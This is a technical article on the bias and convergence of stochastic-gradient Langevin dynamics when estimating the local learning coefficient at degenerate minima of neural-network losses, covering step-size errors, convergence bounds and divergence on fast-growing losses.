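# Convergence and bias of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics near degenerate minima

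## What does the sampler have to do, and where can it go wrong?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws random samples from a probability distribution over a model's parameters. As in ordinary neural-network training, each step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of data and moves the parameters downhill. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise of a prescribed size, so the parameters keep moving through the low-loss region instead of settling at its lowest point. Welling and Teh (2011) proposed the method in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* as a way to do Bayesian statistics on large datasets that takes little computation.

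Researchers also now start SGLD at a trained network to estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes how much room there is around the network's parameters at nearly the same loss. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many different parameters give the same predictions. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) surveys the convergence theorems for SGLD and finds that they rest on assumptions that often fail for such models. The estimates are nevertheless accurate on some networks whose coefficient is known, and nobody can fully explain why.

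### Degenerate minima

The vector w holds a model's d parameters. The training loss L_n(w) is the negative log-probability the model assigns to an example, averaged over n training examples. L(w) is the same average over the whole population the examples come from. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If all its eigenvalues at a minimum are positive, the loss curves upward in every direction there. At a degenerate minimum, at least one eigenvalue is zero.

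Neural networks have many degenerate minima. For example, the smallest two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a weight y. If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to x²y², which is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the minima form two crossing lines. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue everywhere on those lines, and the whole Hessian is zero where they cross. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks alongside neural networks as singular models of this kind.

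Where curvature vanishes, volume still gives a usable description. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that a larger volume of parameters lies within a given small tolerance. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) informally describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves. At a non-degenerate minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1 whatever the curvature, because the Hessian affects only the constant c.

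Three small losses illustrate the possibilities.

| Loss | V(δ) | λ | m | Fall in V as δ goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ax²/2 | 2(2δ/a)^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 100-fold |
| Quartic, x⁴ | 2δ^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Crossing, x²y², with x and y between −1 and 1 | δ^(1/2) (4 + 2 log(1/δ)) | 1/2 | 2 | 55-fold |

The crossing has the same λ as the quadratic, but its volume falls more slowly because of the logarithm. Fitting a plain power law to the two volumes in the last row would give an exponent of about 0.43. Away from the origin, each arm of the cross is an ordinary trough with λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the crossing point differs from its neighbours only in multiplicity.

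For more complicated losses, algebraic geometry provides a general method, which is to change coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a single product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element picks up factors u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that reach it. If there are several coordinate patches, λ is the smallest value across them, and m is the largest count among the patches that reach that value. The three examples are already in this form with every h_j = 0. Finding the coordinates is the hard part. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for polynomials in two variables, and formulas exist for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. For most networks of practical interest,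 estimation is the only option.

### Why an average loss reveals a volume exponent

We shift the loss so that its minimum is zero and define Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tL(w)) dw over a neighbourhood of the minimum. The factor exp(−tL) suppresses parameters whose loss is much above 1/t, so Z(t) behaves like the volume V(1/t), up to a constant: Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). Hence −log Z(t) grows as λ log t, with smaller corrections. Differentiating −log Z(t) with respect to t brings a factor of L down inside the integral, which gives exactly the average of L under the density proportional to exp(−tL). The derivative of λ log t is λ/t, so the average loss is about λ/t, and t times the average loss is about λ.

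If x ranges over the whole line, the average is exactly 1/(2t) for the quadratic and 1/(4t) for the quartic. These are cases of the equipartition theorem, with 1/t as the temperature. Lau and colleagues note that one can view the learning coefficient as a heat capacity.

To use this on a trained network with parameters w*, Lau and colleagues sample from the target distribution

π(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

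and compute the estimator

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over π. The product nβ plays the part of t. The number β is an inverse temperature, and the localization strength γ sets a Gaussian pull towards w*, which keeps the samples near the network under study.

The standard choice is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 8,700 for a hundred thousand examples and about 72,000 for a million. Watanabe derived it to compute the Bayesian free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data averaged over all parameters. He proved that the average of nL_n equals the free energy at exactly one inverse temperature, and that this inverse temperature approaches 1/log n. Other choices of β also work if one wants only λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves, under technical conditions,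 that the estimator with a sharply bounded neighbourhood converges to λ whenever β goes to zero while nβ goes to infinity. Practitioners often use values other than 1/log n. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples the same kind of target on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, to compute a related set of posterior statistics.

### From a diffusion to SGLD

The samplers all derive from one continuous-time process, the Langevin diffusion:

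dW = ½ ∇log π(W) dt + dB,

where B is Brownian motion. For the target above, ∇log π(w) = −nβ∇L_n(w) − γ(w − w*), so the drift points downhill in the loss and back towards w*. Under fairly mild conditions π is the stationary distribution of this process: if W has distribution π at one moment, it has distribution π at every later moment. Mixing is the approach to that distribution from some other start.

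A computer has to take discrete steps. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) uses

w_{k+1} = w_k + (ε/2) ∇log π(w_k) + √ε η_k,

where η_k is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The step size ε thus fixes both the drift, ε/2 times the gradient, and the variance of the noise, ε. (Some authors write a drift of ε and a variance of 2ε; a step size in their notation corresponds to one twice as large here.) SGLD replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a minibatch of b examples:

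w_{k+1} = w_k − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_b(w_k) + γ(w_k − w*)] + √ε η_k,

where L_b is the average loss on that minibatch.

In the original algorithm, the step size ε shrinks towards zero during the run, and the algorithm's justification depends on this. The noise that SGLD injects has variance ε, while the minibatch noise contributes a variance proportional to ε². As ε falls, the injected noise dominates and the error from taking discrete steps disappears, so Welling and Teh could leave out the accept–reject test that classical samplers use to correct such errors. Shrinking the steps also slows the chain down, and Welling and Teh mention holding ε constant below some critical level as an alternative. Estimates of the learning coefficient normally hold ε constant, so the errors from minibatch noise and discrete steps remain for the whole run, and their size has to be measured empirically.

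The chain starts at w*, where the loss is usually lower than anywhere nearby. Early samples therefore have too little excess loss, and users discard them as burn-in. Lau and colleagues threw away the first 90% of each chain in their deep linear network experiments and averaged over the rest.

### Where the errors enter

A fixed step size makes the chain settle into a distribution that differs from π, even with exact gradients and unlimited running time. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting for accuracy. In their experience, steps that are too large cause overestimates or numerical overflow, and steps that are too small cause underestimates because they keep the chain from reaching equilibrium.

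Minibatch noise adds random motion beyond the injected noise. Its variance per step is (ε/2)²(nβ)²/b times the variance of the gradient across individual examples, so a large nβ magnifies it and a large batch reduces it. Noise in the recorded losses is a separate problem. Lau and colleagues save computation by averaging the minibatch losses that the sampler already calculates. These are unbiased estimates of the full loss, so a longer average removes the noise. Estimators based on the variance of the loss are more affected, because recording noise inflates that variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) subtracts the inflation but does not correct any bias in where the chain goes.

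Incomplete mixing is harder to notice. How far the chain has mixed depends on its diffusion time, which is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For their smallest networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and ran 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a diffusion time of 0.005. In a direction where the loss is exactly flat, only the Gaussian pull brings the chain to equilibrium, which takes a diffusion time of about 2/γ = 2. Exactly flat directions add no excess loss of their own, so incomplete mixing there need not ruin the estimate. It is more worrying in directions that are nearly flat, or flat only until the chain has gone some distance. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the recorded loss can indicate significant underestimation.

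If the chain runs longer, it may instead leave the basin (the region around the minimum under study). Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, sampled around known critical points of a very small network. At points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size let the chain drop into a different configuration with lower loss. The average loss can then fall below L_n(w*), which makes λ̂ negative even though a volume exponent cannot be negative. Smaller steps helped, but the chain needed more of them.

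These errors can also offset one another. A chain that takes steps that are too large and stops too early may give the right value by accident, so agreement with a known λ at one setting is weak evidence that the chain sampled π.

The target itself differs from the one in the theorems, and no improvement in the sampler changes that. The theorems concern a bounded neighbourhood, while the Gaussian pull is soft and extends over the whole parameter space. Its effect on a quadratic direction is easy to compute. The target variance of x is 1/(nβa + γ), so the direction contributes

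½ · nβa/(nβa + γ)

to λ̂ instead of ½. It contributes half of its proper amount when a = γ/(nβ). With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1 that curvature is about 0.000014, and nearly every curved direction counts in full. With nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000 it is about 167. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports the dependence directly: for one fixed trained model, the estimate varied log-linearly with γ.

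Weakening the pull toward w* does not fully solve the problem. For any fixed γ, the Gaussian gives some weight to every parameter, even distant ones. As n grows, exact samples from π would therefore gather where the loss is lowest in the whole space and, among equally good minima, where λ is smallest, which may be far from w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their soft version recovers the local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave those conditions open. In practice, the samples probably stay local partly because the chain does not travel far, so incomplete exploration may help the measurement even though it is an error in sampling π. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that understanding what determines the region a chain effectively covers is central to explaining why these samplers work.

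Finally, λ describes V(δ) only in the limit as δ goes to zero, and the estimator reaches it only as n goes to infinity. Even with exact sampling in a correctly bounded neighbourhood, the estimate at finite n includes a random error from the dataset, which in general shrinks only as 1/√(log n). The estimate also reflects the shape of the loss at the scale 1/(nβ) and not below it. For example, the loss x⁴ + ax²/2 with a = 0.001 has a non-degenerate minimum, so λ is 1/2, but at nβ = 72,000 the quartic term still dominates, and exact sampling gives about 0.27.

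## How much does a finite step size distort the result?

For a quadratic loss the answer is exact. Write U = −log π, leaving out the constant, and take a single direction x in which U = hx²/2. If the loss has curvature a along x, then h = nβa + γ. One ULA step is

x_{k+1} = (1 − εh/2) x_k + √ε η_k,

so each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − εh/2)² and then adds ε. The variance settles where these two effects balance, at

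v = 1/(h(1 − εh/4)).

A finite step size makes the chain's variance exceed the target of 1/h. With a weak pull towards w*, the direction contributes ½/(1 − εh/4) to λ̂ instead of ½. The excess is 1% at εh = 0.04, 11% at εh = 0.4 and 100% at εh = 2. At εh = 2 the drift carries the chain to the minimum in one step from any position, so only the fresh noise remains, and its variance ε is twice the target. For larger steps the chain overshoots the minimum, and from εh = 4 onwards its variance grows without limit.

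With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the step size that Lau and colleagues used on their smallest networks, a loss curvature of 1 gives εh = 0.036 and an excess of 0.9%. A curvature of 11 gives an excess of 11%, and the chain becomes unstable at a curvature of about 111. The localization term also contributes to h, so with the γ of 50,000 from *Patterning in Practice*, ULA is stable only if ε is below 8 × 10⁻⁵, even in an exactly flat direction.

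With many directions the errors add up. For small steps each direction adds about εh/8 to λ̂, so the total error is roughly

(ε nβ/8) × (trace of the Hessian of the loss).

The stiffest directions dominate this sum, and flat ones add almost nothing. With 99 directions of curvature 1 and one of curvature 100, at the same settings, the true λ is 50 and ULA gives about 55. The stiff direction accounts for 4.5 of the excess of 5.

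The same recursion also describes a chain that has not yet settled. If the chain starts at the minimum, its variance after k steps is v(1 − (1 − εh/2)^{2k}), which is too small at first. *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) bounds the error for Gaussian targets by the sum of an early-stopping error, which decays at the rate of the flattest direction, and a discretization error, which grows with ε and with the square root of the summed curvatures. These two errors have opposite signs in λ̂. After 10,000 steps at the settings above, a direction with curvature 11 contributes 11% too much and one with curvature 0.006 contributes about 11% too little, so the errors almost cancel when the two contributions are added.

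### Bounds for other losses

Outside the quadratic case, the distribution ULA converges to rarely has a formula, so theorists prove upper bounds on its distance from π. The bounds below use the ε defined earlier, which is twice the step size in most of the original papers.

The strongest common assumption is strong convexity, which means that the curvature of U lies between two positive numbers, h_min and h_max, in every direction and at every point. Their ratio κ = h_max/h_min is the condition number. Results under this assumption usually bound the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to become samples from the other. *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* (Pedrotti and Whalley, 2026) proves new estimates of the stationary bias in this setting. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in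 ridge-separable models* (Chen, Pedrotti and Whalley, 2026) restates the result as a bias of at most 3ε√(κ h_max d) for ε up to 2/h_max. This bound is linear in the step size and grows as the square root of the dimension. If every curvature equals h, the exact bias for small steps is (ε/8)√(hd), so the bound is 24 times too large.

The quadratic calculation suggests that the average curvature should matter more than the maximum. Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2026), in *Improved Guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with Average Smoothness*, proved a version of this for strongly convex U. ULA adds independent noise to each coordinate, so the expected rise in U caused by the noise depends on the coordinate-wise curvatures added together. They obtain

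W₂² ≤ (h_av/h_min + 1) εd/4

for the stationary distribution, where h_av averages the largest curvature along each coordinate axis. Earlier bounds of this form had h_max in place of h_av. In regression models with correlated inputs, the change improves the bound by a factor of order d. The maximum still limits the step, however, because the theorem requires ε ≤ 2/h_max.

Without convexity, a common replacement is a functional inequality, a condition on how test functions can vary under π. The Poincaré inequality with constant ρ is

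Var(f) ≤ E‖∇f‖²/ρ for every smooth f.

In words, a function with a small average slope cannot vary much. Two well-separated clumps of probability violate this unless ρ is tiny: a function that equals 0 on one clump and 1 on the other, and changes only in the nearly empty gap, has a large variance and almost no average slope. The log-Sobolev inequality with constant α is

E[g² log g²] − E[g²] log E[g²] ≤ (2/α) E‖∇g‖² for every smooth g.

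The left side of the log-Sobolev inequality is an entropy, which is more sensitive than a variance to rare large values. The inequality implies the Poincaré inequality with the same constant, and it also implies that π has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It holds with α = h_min when U is strongly convex, but it also holds for many non-convex U.

These constants directly bound how fast the continuous process converges to π. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, falls to at most e^(−αT) times its initial value after diffusion time T. Under a Poincaré inequality, the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the variance of that ratio under π, falls to at most e^(−ρT) times its initial value.

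Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, carried the log-Sobolev result over to ULA. They assume only the inequality and a bound h_max on the size of the curvature, positive or negative. During a step ULA keeps using the gradient from the step's starting point, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the cost of this at order dε² in KL divergence, plus a term for the drift. Meanwhile the diffusion shrinks the existing divergence by a factor of about 1 − αε/2. Balancing the gain against the loss leaves a stationary KL divergence of order ε, and Vempala and Wibisono's bound is

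KL ≤ 4εd h_max²/α, for ε ≤ α/(2h_max²).

They also point out that the bound is loose. For a Gaussian with equal curvatures, the exact divergence is about dε²h²/64, which shrinks as the square of the step size.

In *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (2021), Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for Rényi divergences, which are stronger than KL; the order-2 divergence equals log(1 + χ²). They also gave the first guarantee for ULA under a Poincaré inequality alone. If the gradient is Lipschitz (the curvature is bounded), reaching a Rényi divergence δ takes on the order of d³h_max²/(ρ²δ) steps, compared with d h_max²/(α²δ) under a log-Sobolev inequality. Part of the increase comes from the start of the run, because a typical starting divergence is of order d and a Poincaré inequality guarantees only that the divergence decreases linearly in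 time until it falls below 1. The Poincaré theorem covers a run of a prescribed length and does not bound the stationary bias.

Karimi, Hsieh and Krause (2022), in *A Dynamical System View of Langevin-Based Non-Convex Sampling*, prove convergence under even weaker assumptions. They require a Lipschitz gradient and conditions that keep the chain from drifting away, but no functional inequality with a known constant. However, their step sizes shrink to zero and the theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate the error in λ̂ at a fixed ε.

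### From a distance to an error in λ̂

A small distance between distributions does not guarantee a small error in λ̂, because the estimator multiplies the average loss by nβ. Consider 10,000 directions, each with loss curvature 1, at nβ = 72,000 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The Wasserstein distance between the chain's distribution and π is 0.0017, but λ̂ exceeds its true value of 5,000 by 45.

The average excess loss, about λ/(nβ), is only 0.069 in the example, so an estimate accurate to 1% requires measuring the average loss to within 0.0007.

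For a Wasserstein bound, the conversion follows from expanding the loss around a sample from π. If the pull is weak, the error in λ̂ is at most

W₂ √(E‖∇U‖²) + h_max W₂²/2,

and integration by parts shows that E‖∇U‖² equals the average trace of the Hessian of U. That trace is 7.2 × 10⁸ in the example, so the first term multiplies W₂ by about 27,000. For a quadratic loss and small steps the first term is exact.

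*Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (Naldi, Rando et al., 2026) converts a KL bound directly into a bound on the expected loss. The error is at most a constant times √KL + KL/2, and the constant does not depend on the dimension or the temperature. This is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to determine how well ULA minimizes a function. For λ̂, the bound must be multiplied by nβ, and the result is very pessimistic. In the example, the true error is √(d·KL), about 100√KL, while the converted bound is roughly 72,000√KL.

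A chi-squared bound does much better. Let r be the ratio of the chain's density to the target density. The error in λ̂ is the covariance of nβL_n and r under π, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of r is χ². The variance of nβL_n is about λ, as one finds by differentiating log Z(t) a second time. So

|error in λ̂| ≤ √(λχ²), approximately.

This argument does not require a non-degenerate minimum. In the example, χ² is 0.51, which gives a bound of 51, while the true error is 45. A Rényi guarantee of order 2 or more therefore suits this estimator better than a KL guarantee.

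The table applies these conversions to the 10,000-direction example and lists the largest step size for which each theorem guarantees an error of at most 1%. The Rényi row ignores constants and logarithms, and the KL row sets the constant in Naldi and colleagues' conversion to 1.

| Assumption on the target | Stationary error | Source | Largest step for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | W₂ ≈ (ε/8)√(sum of curvatures) | exact calculation | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
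| Strongly convex | W₂ ≤ 3ε√(κ h_max d) | Pedrotti and Whalley | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Strongly convex | W₂² ≤ (h_av/h_min + 1) εd/4 | Dalalyan and Karagulyan | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Log-Sobolev | Rényi divergence of order εd h_max²/α | Chewi and colleagues | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Log-Sobolev | KL ≤ 4εd h_max²/α | Vempala and Wibisono | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

All five rows describe the same Gaussian, so the differences come from the proofs. The average-smoothness bound does poorly because its W₂ shrinks only as √ε and because averaging the curvatures doesn't help when they are all equal, as they are here. Even for a quadratic, the non-convex theorems cannot certify the step sizes that people use.

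### What survives at a degenerate minimum

The simplest degenerate case is quadratic, with loss curvature 1 in some directions and exactly 0 in the others. With γ = 1, the target has variance 1 in each flat direction, which forces both ρ and α to be at most 1. Vempala and Wibisono's theorem covers only steps up to α/(2h_max²), about 10⁻¹⁰. At that step size, a diffusion time of 2, roughly what the flat directions need, would take 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. The exact calculation gives an error of only 0.9% at a step 5,000 times larger. The bound is so loose because it combines the stiffness of the stiffest direction with the flatness of the flattest, although different directions do not interact in a quadratic.

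When the loss is not quadratic, U may not be strongly convex. For the quartic x⁴ it still is, because the Gaussian pull keeps the curvature of U at γ or above, but the curvature 12nβx² + γ grows with x, so it has no upper bound h_max. For the crossing x²y², U is not even convex. At the point x = y = r, its curvature perpendicular to the diagonal is γ − 2nβr², which turns negative at r = 0.0026 when γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000. The loss on the diagonal does not reach 1/(nβ) until r = 0.061, so U is non-convex well inside the region where the samples lie.

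The functional inequalities hold under weaker conditions. Naldi and colleagues prove a log-Sobolev inequality for every target whose loss has a Lipschitz gradient and pulls inward far from the origin, whether or not its minima are degenerate. However, they warn that the constant can shrink exponentially as the dimension or the inverse temperature grows. The inequality also still holds after any bounded change to U, but with a worse constant. At nβ = 72,000, a bump of height 0.01 in the loss changes U by 720, and the guaranteed constant falls exponentially in that number. The curvature bound h_max scales with nβ too, so even with α held fixed the KL bound grows as (nβ)². The Lipschitz condition can also fail, as it does for both the quartic and the crossing, and ULA can then diverge. Chewi and colleagues weaken that condition only for gradients that are rougher or grow more slowly, so their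 result doesn't cover x⁴, whose gradient grows too fast.

The failure of the theorems does not mean that the step-size error is large. To first order in ε, the density that ULA settles into is the target density multiplied by

1 + (ε/8)(‖∇U‖² − 2ΔU) + constant,

where ΔU is the trace of the Hessian of U. For the quadratic this reproduces the shift of εh/8. For the quartic with a negligible pull it raises λ̂ from 0.25 by about 0.25ε√(nβ). At the settings used above that is an error of 0.014%, some 65 times smaller than for a quadratic with curvature 1. The expansion holds only while the chain stays where ε times the curvature is small, so it leaves out the rare excursions that make ULA diverge on a quartic. But it extends the quadratic lesson to degenerate directions. A sampler on x⁴ spends its time where the curvature of U is of order √(nβ), not nβ, and a step that suits the stiff directions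 is very fine there.

### How the error spreads over many directions

Most of the bounds above grow with dimension, so taken literally they would require tiny steps in large models. But Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions*, observe that molecular simulations with closely related integrators use steps of a few femtoseconds whatever the size of the system, up to billions of atoms. They attribute this to W₂ adding up the errors in all coordinates, while most users look at only a few. They measure the largest coordinate error instead and find that it grows only as √(log d) for Gaussian targets. It is also nearly independent of dimension for strongly convex targets in which each variable interacts with few others. The number of steps needed to get K chosen coordinates right is then proportional to K, up to logarithms. They call this effect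 delocalization of bias.

*A hierarchical entropy method for the delocalization of bias* (Lacker and Zhou, 2025) removes a logarithmic factor, relaxes the convexity requirement and adds targets with many weak interactions. *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin* (2026) extends the effect to two samplers that use momentum.

The learning coefficient does not benefit in the same way, because λ̂ depends on every direction at once. A counterexample from Chen and colleagues shows how small errors add up across coordinates. It uses d independent copies of a one-dimensional distribution for which ULA shifts the mean by δ. Each coordinate has the small error δ, but the sum of the coordinates divided by √d has error √d·δ. Rotating the axes to make this scaled sum a coordinate puts the whole error in that coordinate.

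The stationary bias in λ̂ behaves like the undivided sum, so it grows in proportion to d if the curvatures stay comparable. Because λ usually grows too, the relative error need not get worse. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite supports this for averages over coordinates, where a constant step size is enough in any dimension. The average loss per direction resembles such an average, but a quadratic loss grows too fast to meet the theorem's Lipschitz condition.

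More data can also help, but the reason it helps does not apply at a degenerate minimum. For regression-type models with N data points and d parameters, the 2026 paper by Chen, Pedrotti and Whalley bounds the error in the worst single direction. The number of steps needed grows as √N when N is well below d, and does not depend on d when N is above about d². In between, near N = d, it can grow as √d, and the error in the mean peaked in that range in simulated 20-dimensional logistic regressions. The large-N result relies on the posterior becoming nearly Gaussian as data accumulate, which does not happen at a degenerate minimum, however large N becomes.

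Users often compare λ̂ between checkpoints of one network to look for changes, so relative accuracy is not always what they need. A step-size error that was the same at every checkpoint would cancel, but by the trace formula the error changes whenever the total curvature changes. At nβ = 72,000 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a rise in the Hessian trace from 10,000 to 20,000 raises λ̂ by about 45 even if λ stays the same. Halving ε would halve this increase and have almost no effect on a change in λ̂ caused by a real change in λ, provided that the chain runs for the same diffusion time.

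## Why can the chain diverge when the continuous process does not?

The small step-size error calculated for x⁴ leaves out rare excursions far from the minimum. If the loss grows faster than a quadratic, every fixed step size has a distance from the minimum beyond which the chain is unstable.

### How an excursion grows

Take U = cx⁴. Without the noise, one ULA step is

x → x − 2εcx³ = x(1 − 2εcx²).

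The drift always points towards the minimum, but once x² > 1/(εc) the step carries the chain past the minimum and leaves it farther away on the other side. The slope there is steeper, so the next step overshoots by more. Far out, each step roughly cubes the distance. A chain that starts 50% beyond the threshold exceeds the largest single-precision number in five steps.

The Langevin diffusion avoids this because its drift changes continuously with its position, whereas ULA keeps the initial drift for the whole step. Without noise, the diffusion follows dx/dt = −2cx³, whose solution satisfies x(t)² ≤ 1/(4ct) from any starting point. After time ε, the length of one step, it is therefore within half the threshold distance of the minimum.

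On the crossing x²y², the curvature of U across the valley y = 0 is 2nβx², which grows with distance from the crossing point. The curvature reaches the quadratic stability limit of 4/ε at x² = 2/(εnβ). The table gives both thresholds for a million examples, where nβ = 72,382. The third column gives the size, in standard deviations, of the random kick that would carry a chain on x⁴ from the minimum to its threshold in one step.

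| Step size ε | Threshold on x⁴ | Kick needed on x⁴ | Threshold along the valley of x²y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 | 74,000 | 23.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 | 7,400 | 7.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 37 | 0.53 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.12 | 3.7 | 0.17 |

With γ = 1, the target extends along the valley to about |x| = 1. At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the unstable region is far outside this range. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the unstable region begins at |x| = 0.53, so the chain cannot sample the outer part of the valley correctly.

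The chain can pass the valley's threshold without overflowing. As y oscillates more widely, the update x → x(1 − εnβy²) pulls x back towards the crossing, where the oscillation dies down. When y starts at 7% of the threshold distance, the noiseless recursion recovers if x starts 22% beyond the threshold but overflows if x starts 58% beyond it. Too large a step size can therefore shorten the stretch of valley that the chain explores, even when nothing visibly fails.

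### What the divergence theorems prove

In 1996, Roberts and Tweedie showed that ULA fails to converge for a class of targets whose log-density is a polynomial with degenerate critical points, as Hitchcock and Hoogland recount.

Mattingly, Stuart and Higham (2002), in *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations*, worked out the case dX = −X³dt + dB, the Langevin diffusion for U = x⁴/2. The continuous process converges exponentially fast to its stationary distribution. For ULA, they proved that from every starting point and at every step size there is a positive probability that

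|x_k| ≥ 2^k/√ε for every k ≥ 1.

The proof uses one very large noise term at the start. After that, each overshoot at least triples the distance from the minimum, and ordinary noise is too small to undo this growth. The chain therefore has no stationary distribution, and its time averages need not approach a common limit.

Proofs of convergence usually combine two conditions. A minorization condition guarantees that the chain has some minimum chance of landing in the same smaller set from anywhere in a bounded region. A Lyapunov condition requires a function that grows with distance and shrinks on average when the chain is far out, so that the chain keeps returning to the bounded region. Mattingly and colleagues show that taking discrete steps preserves the minorization condition but can destroy the Lyapunov condition, which concerns the whole space.

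Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) proved in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* that smaller steps do not stop the chain's averages from diverging. They divide a fixed diffusion time T into N steps. For a one-dimensional equation with constant noise and a drift that grows at least as fast as some power |x|^a with a > 1, the average of |x_N|^p tends to infinity as N grows, for every p ≥ 1, while the same average for the exact process stays finite. Yet for drifts like −x³, almost every individual path converges to the exact one. The averages diverge because of events whose probability may be exponentially small but on which the chain's distance from the origin grows double-exponentially.

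The expected loss on x⁴ is an average of this kind, so the mean of λ̂ over all possible runs diverges as the steps shrink, even though nearly every run gives a sensible value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland summarize the theorem as saying that ULA diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hutzenthaler and colleagues prove slightly less. They note that a drift like x log|x| grows faster than linearly, but too slowly for their argument.

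### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Standard convergence theorems for SGLD exclude runaway growth by assumption. In their survey, Hitchcock and Hoogland find two common conditions. One is a global Lipschitz condition on ∇log π. The other asks for a Lyapunov function V with bounded second derivatives that satisfies

‖∇V‖² + ‖∇log π‖² ≤ CV

everywhere. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so this condition also limits ∇log π to linear growth.

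Deep linear networks violate both. With N layers, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, so the squared error has degree 2N. The top-degree terms could cancel only for exceptional datasets, which have probability zero if the inputs have a density. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the loss has degree exactly 2N with probability one. Its gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1 and is linear only for a single layer. The Gaussian pull has too low a degree to change this.

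They attribute the fast growth to the degenerate critical points. In deep linear networks the two do go together: a single layer has neither, and two or more layers have both, because multiplying weights produces both. But they are different properties:

- The loss x² + x⁴ has curvature 2 at its minimum, so λ = 1/2 as for any non-degenerate minimum. ULA diverges on it just as it does on x⁴.
- The loss (1 + x⁴)^(1/4) − 1 behaves like x⁴/4 near zero, so its minimum is degenerate with λ = 1/4. Its slope never exceeds 1, and with a Gaussian pull ULA has a stationary distribution at every step size below 4/γ.

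The degree lemma therefore shows that the standard theorems do not apply to deep linear networks, because the theorems' assumptions fail far from the minimum. But this failure gives no reason to expect a large error near a degenerate minimum, where the chain spends its time.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. Lytras, Makras and Sabanis (2026), in *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity*, analyse nanochat, a small language model in the GPT-2 lineage. They prove that the eigenvalues of its Hessian stay above −C(1 + ‖w‖)^(12D+2), where D is the number of layers, and attribute the large exponent to depth. With 12 layers the exponent is 146. But this only limits how negative the curvature can become, and the actual growth could be much slower.

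### Why an unstable chain can look stable

On x⁴ with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a single kick would have to be 7,400 standard deviations long to reach the threshold. The chain is more likely to get there through several smaller kicks in a row, but the logarithm of the escape probability is still proportional to −1/(ε²c), so dividing the step size by ten multiplies that logarithm by 100. A run of 10,000 steps will very probably overflow at ε = 10⁻³, but no feasible run will at ε = 10⁻⁴.

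Before it escapes, the chain settles into a nearly steady distribution close to π. The small error in λ̂ calculated earlier for the quartic applies to this temporary distribution. A time average can therefore estimate λ accurately even though the chain has no stationary distribution.

Users commonly discard runs that return NaN ("not a number", a typical result of overflow). This does little harm if escapes are rare. Hutzenthaler and colleagues cite a result by Milstein and Tretyakov that averages converge if one discards trajectories that leave a sufficiently large sphere.

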